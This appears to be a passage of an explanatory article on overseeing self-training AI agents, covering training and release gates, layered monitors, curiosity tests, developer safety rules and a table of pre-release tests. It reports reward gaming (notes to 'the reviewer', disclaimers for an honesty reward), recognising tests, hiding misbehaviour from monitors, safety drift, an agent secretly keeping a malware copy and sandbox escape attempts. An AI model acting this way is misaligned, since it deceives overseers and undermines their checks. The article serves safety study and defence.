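Systems such as SPADE, in which a model writes its own environments, would make this harder. If 10% of 100,000 self-written environments were flawed and reviewers caught 90% of those, 1,000 flawed environments would still enter training. An agent that favours high rewards might practise in them more than in the sound ones. Human examples can steer what a model writes, as in R-Few, but each environment would still need to be checked.

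Penalising the agent whenever a monitor catches it misbehaving may teach it to hide the behaviour instead of giving it up. Anthropic modified its training classifier to avoid creating this incentive. Discarding the rejected records can also bias what the agent learns, as Orseau and Armstrong warned about interrupted episodes.

### May the update be kept?

If the record gets through, the night's training changes the network. Engineers can test the new version on tasks the agent didn't choose, and restore the previous one if the new one is worse. Anthropic did something similar in February 2026, when it discarded three days of training for its model Mythos Preview. The model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It also kept adding disclaimers to collect a reward meant for honesty. The engineers resumed from an earlier copy and changed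 the training environments.

This gate can miss a decline in small steps. For example, the refusal rate of Shao and colleagues' coding agent fell by an average of 15 percentage points per round over three rounds. If the decline was even, a rule that allowed each version to be up to 20 points worse than the last would have passed every version. Applying the same limit to the total drop from the original would have caught the problem in the second round.

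Restoring an old copy also doesn't undo what the discarded version did elsewhere. The discarded version may already have graded answers or generated training data for other models. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, OpenAI's guidelines call for developers to keep such uses traceable so they can remove the effects if necessary.

### May the new version be deployed?

At the last gate, the manufacturer decides whether to send the cap-crushing update to thousands of other kitchens. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides this decision into stages. A model starts in sandboxed research, then goes to employees and finally to the public, and it must pass a safety review before each move. OpenAI relies more on containment in the first stage and more on the model's own alignment as the model gets more access.

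A model can pass a test by recognising it and behaving better than usual. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI recommends tracking whether models recognise tests and setting thresholds that block further progress.

An agent that keeps learning after release will soon differ from the version the reviewers tested. The manufacturer can either freeze the robot's learning, or approve the learning process and keep the other three gates working in every kitchen.

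### Budgets, layers and repeated tests

Sheth and colleagues suggest several safeguards for open-ended agents. They present them as research directions and report no experiments of their own.

A novelty or complexity budget would limit how much each new artefact can differ from the last, so that people can keep up. Choosing what to measure is difficult. If the budget counted prediction error, random noise would use it up. A tiny change can also be dangerous, such as deleting the line that tells an agent to ask first. A budget is therefore more useful for slowing an agent down than for judging whether a particular change is safe.

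In layered oversight, monitors that need few resources screen every action and pass suspicious cases to monitors that are more capable or need more resources. Suppose 100 of a million actions are dangerous. A first monitor flags 95 of them, along with 1% of the harmless actions, or about 10,000. If the second monitor confirms 95% of the dangerous cases it receives, the system stops about 90. The second monitor reduces false alarms, but it never receives the five dangerous cases the first one missed, and it misses about five more. If both monitors checked every action and either could block it, they would miss far fewer dangerous actions, as long as their errors were independent, but they would also block many more harmless ones.

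Continuous evaluation would test the system throughout its life, with tests that change as its abilities do. Developers would also need a fixed set of tests, because a falling score could otherwise mean either a worse agent or a harder test. The tests would need to run before each change takes effect. Regular tests showed that Shao and colleagues' customer service agent had become unsafe, but only after the change had taken effect.

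Some researchers expect groups of open-ended agents to develop cooperative behaviour on their own. Sheth and colleagues answer that cooperation in controlled settings may not carry over to less controlled ones, and that group dynamics can also amplify failures. Others value open-ended search because it can expose a model's weaknesses and make it more robust. Sheth and colleagues accept this benefit but say that safety analysis is still needed.

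The last objection is that safeguards may not work on such systems, or may prevent too much useful discovery. Sheth and colleagues reply that finding risks early can preserve the benefits and avoid excessive regulation later. That addresses the concern about lost discovery, but it isn't evidence that the safeguards would work.

### Speed, novelty and safety

Sheth and colleagues also claim that speed, novelty and safety form an "impossible triangle", a structural trade-off in which improving any two necessarily makes the third worse. Their evidence is a diagram and one example, OpenClaw. It reportedly passed 300,000 users within 60 days, its registry of add-on skills grew to more than 5,400, and an audit found 512 vulnerabilities in the registry. Sheth and colleagues don't compare the registry with a slower-growing or less novel one, so these figures don't show that growth caused the vulnerabilities.

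The claim is therefore an assertion, and too strong as stated. An agent stuck in front of a noisy television can become faster and make more useful discoveries by ignoring the screen, without becoming less safe. A program that checks mathematical proofs can let a system produce new results quickly without accepting wrong ones.

A weaker claim, that more output and novelty prevent full review only when the work exceeds reviewers' capacity, is easier to defend. Suppose reviewers have 40 hours a day in total and must check 100 artefacts that take 12 minutes each. This takes 20 hours, so output can double and everything will still be checked. If greater novelty then doubles the time per artefact, the work takes 80 hours and half of it goes unchecked. More reviewers or better tools would remove the conflict until output or novelty grew enough to exceed the new capacity.

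Safety work currently slows developers down. OpenAI writes that its new requirements delay releases, and Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers. Sheth and colleagues draw a more modest conclusion than their triangle suggests, which is that developers should state the balance openly and allow more exploration in art or games than in robotics.

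### Testing for costly curiosity

Before release, developers would also want to know whether a model explores when it shouldn't. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, include this question in a set of 29 tests that they ran on 13 language models. They define curiosity as a drive to explore beyond the assigned task or permitted scope, and measure it in two ways:

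- The model receives 200 ambiguous requests, and the researchers record how often it asks for clarification.
- The model answers 150 multiple-choice questions in which it can explore something unknown at a cost to safety, and they record how often it does.

The curiosity score is the average of the two rates, and a higher score counts as riskier. Curiosity scores were generally lower than scores for the other motives in the study. Many models scored around 0.5 or higher for sycophancy and for favouring AI over people. In Qwen models, step-by-step reasoning raised the average score across all five motives by 18% to 33%, but that figure doesn't isolate curiosity.

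Combining the two rates makes the score hard to interpret, because asking a user to clarify is usually good behaviour. A model that asks in 60% of cases and never chooses costly exploration scores 0.3, the same as a model that never asks and chooses costly exploration 60% of the time. A release decision should therefore use only the rate of costly exploration. A model that never chose the costly option in 150 questions could still choose it about 2% of the time. The test also examines a fixed model's answers, so it doesn't measure what an agent would do with real tools or after months of choosing its own training.

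Huang and colleagues calculate an overall risk score by multiplying scores for motive, capability and the ability to evade monitoring. Across the 13 models, this score had a correlation of 0.84 with failure rates in 400 simulated cases, where a failure meant doing something harmful without the monitor noticing. With so few models, the true correlation could plausibly lie between about 0.54 and 0.95. The correlation is also for the overall score, so it doesn't validate the curiosity tests separately.

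Five of the 20 simulated scenarios involve curiosity, but at least one published example is a poor test of it. An agent that was supposed to destroy a malware sample secretly kept a copy. The researchers attribute this to curiosity, but the agent's instructions had told it to save the dangerous part in a hidden folder, so it may have been following them.

Training one Qwen model against its three worst motives cut its failure rate from 32% to 25%. Warning the monitor about the model's most common forms of evasion reduced the rate further, to 22%. Curiosity was not one of the three motives because the model already scored low on it.

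### What developers now require

Developers' rules used to focus on release. Under OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field needed safeguards before deployment, and only a "Critical" one also needed them during development. After the incidents of summer 2026, OpenAI extended the checks to training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, proposes requiring developers to provide structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run for a frontier model.

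Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard.

*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by the Chinese journalist 卜, describes how the review would work. A second person looks for flaws in the safety case and writes a dissenting report, to which the training team must respond. Senior leaders then review the case, and any of them can veto the run. If a new security flaw later undermines the case, a prepared plan pauses all affected runs. A run also stops automatically if nobody acknowledges an urgent alert in time.

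OpenAI's September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning. Its November post adds the staged reviews before internal and public use and says frontier training should have no live internet access.

Anthropic now requires every repaired training environment to pass a new review before reuse. When outside evaluators test models with reduced cyber safeguards, Anthropic asks them to verify the sandbox before each evaluation and to have the model try to escape it under close supervision. It also asks them to confirm that every challenge has a solution, because agents often look for other ways to finish an impossible task.

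An agent that writes its own tasks complicates these reviews because it changes the training run after reviewers have approved the run. A safety case for such an agent would also have to cover how the agent generates tasks and how developers filter them.

Most of these checks still depend on the company's own staff. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) reports that on 30 November OpenAI proposed industry-wide capability thresholds that developers could cross only after demonstrating sufficient safeguards. The first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model. OpenAI would set the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

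InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's proposal leaves open how its limits would be enforced, and that outsiders can't verify the perplexity figures OpenAI publishes. OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledges that perplexity also doesn't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. It could also miss much of what an agent gains by practising on tasks it chooses.

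### Tests that should block a release

In the table below, "exists" means researchers or developers have run the test or something close to it, and "proposed" means they have described it. "Inferred" means the test follows from how the failure works rather than from a published trial. The blocking results are all inferred, and developers would need to adjust them to the possible harm.

| Failure | Test before deployment | Result that should block release | Status of the test |
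|---|---|---|---|
| Noise captures the agent | Add a source of randomness that the agent can control | The agent keeps returning to it after long training | Exists: Burda and colleagues; Hou and colleagues |
| Novelty leads to danger once the task is finished | Leave the agent running after it has collected every known reward | It approaches hazards more often than a copy without the bonus | Inferred |
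| The agent neglects a skill it is forgetting | Retest old skills while it chooses its own practice | A safety-related skill falls below its approved level and does not recover | Inferred |
| Self-written tasks teach nothing or teach errors | Compare success on its own tasks with independently checked tasks | Its own score rises while the independent score falls | Exists in part: Liu and colleagues used outside benchmarks |
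| Runs diverge unpredictably | Continue several copies with different random seeds | Any copy crosses a safety limit | Proposed: Ecoffet and colleagues |
| The learner makes its own data easier | Give it a chance to influence its future inputs | It accepts worse results now to get easier inputs later | Exists: Krueger and colleagues |
| Safety drifts during learning | Repeat the same harmful requests before and after self-training | It refuses clearly less often than the originally approved version | Exists: Shao and colleagues |
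| Exploration causes irreversible harm | Have the agent try to escape a sealed copy of its environment | It reaches anything that developers had treated as inaccessible | Exists: Anthropic; OpenAI |
| Correction comes too slowly | Change the task reward and let the agent choose its practice | The old behaviour outlasts a deadline set in advance | Inferred |
| The agent seeks or avoids interruption | Compare agents with and without a novelty bonus | Either one changes its behaviour to cause or prevent interruptions | Inferred |
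| The agent manipulates its internal signals | Add an action that resets its needs | Resetting displaces the task | Exists: Metoyer |
| The agent is overconfident in unfamiliar places | Compare its predicted and actual success on new tasks | It stops practising while its real success rate is still too low | Inferred |
| A language model chooses costly exploration | Offer information at a cost to safety, first in questions and then with tools in a sandbox | It chooses the costly option in any high-stakes case | Questions exist: Huang and colleagues; the matching tool test is inferred |
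| A gate misses violations | Plant known violations among ordinary actions and records | Any severe violation gets through, or reviewers dismiss a correct warning about one | Inferred |
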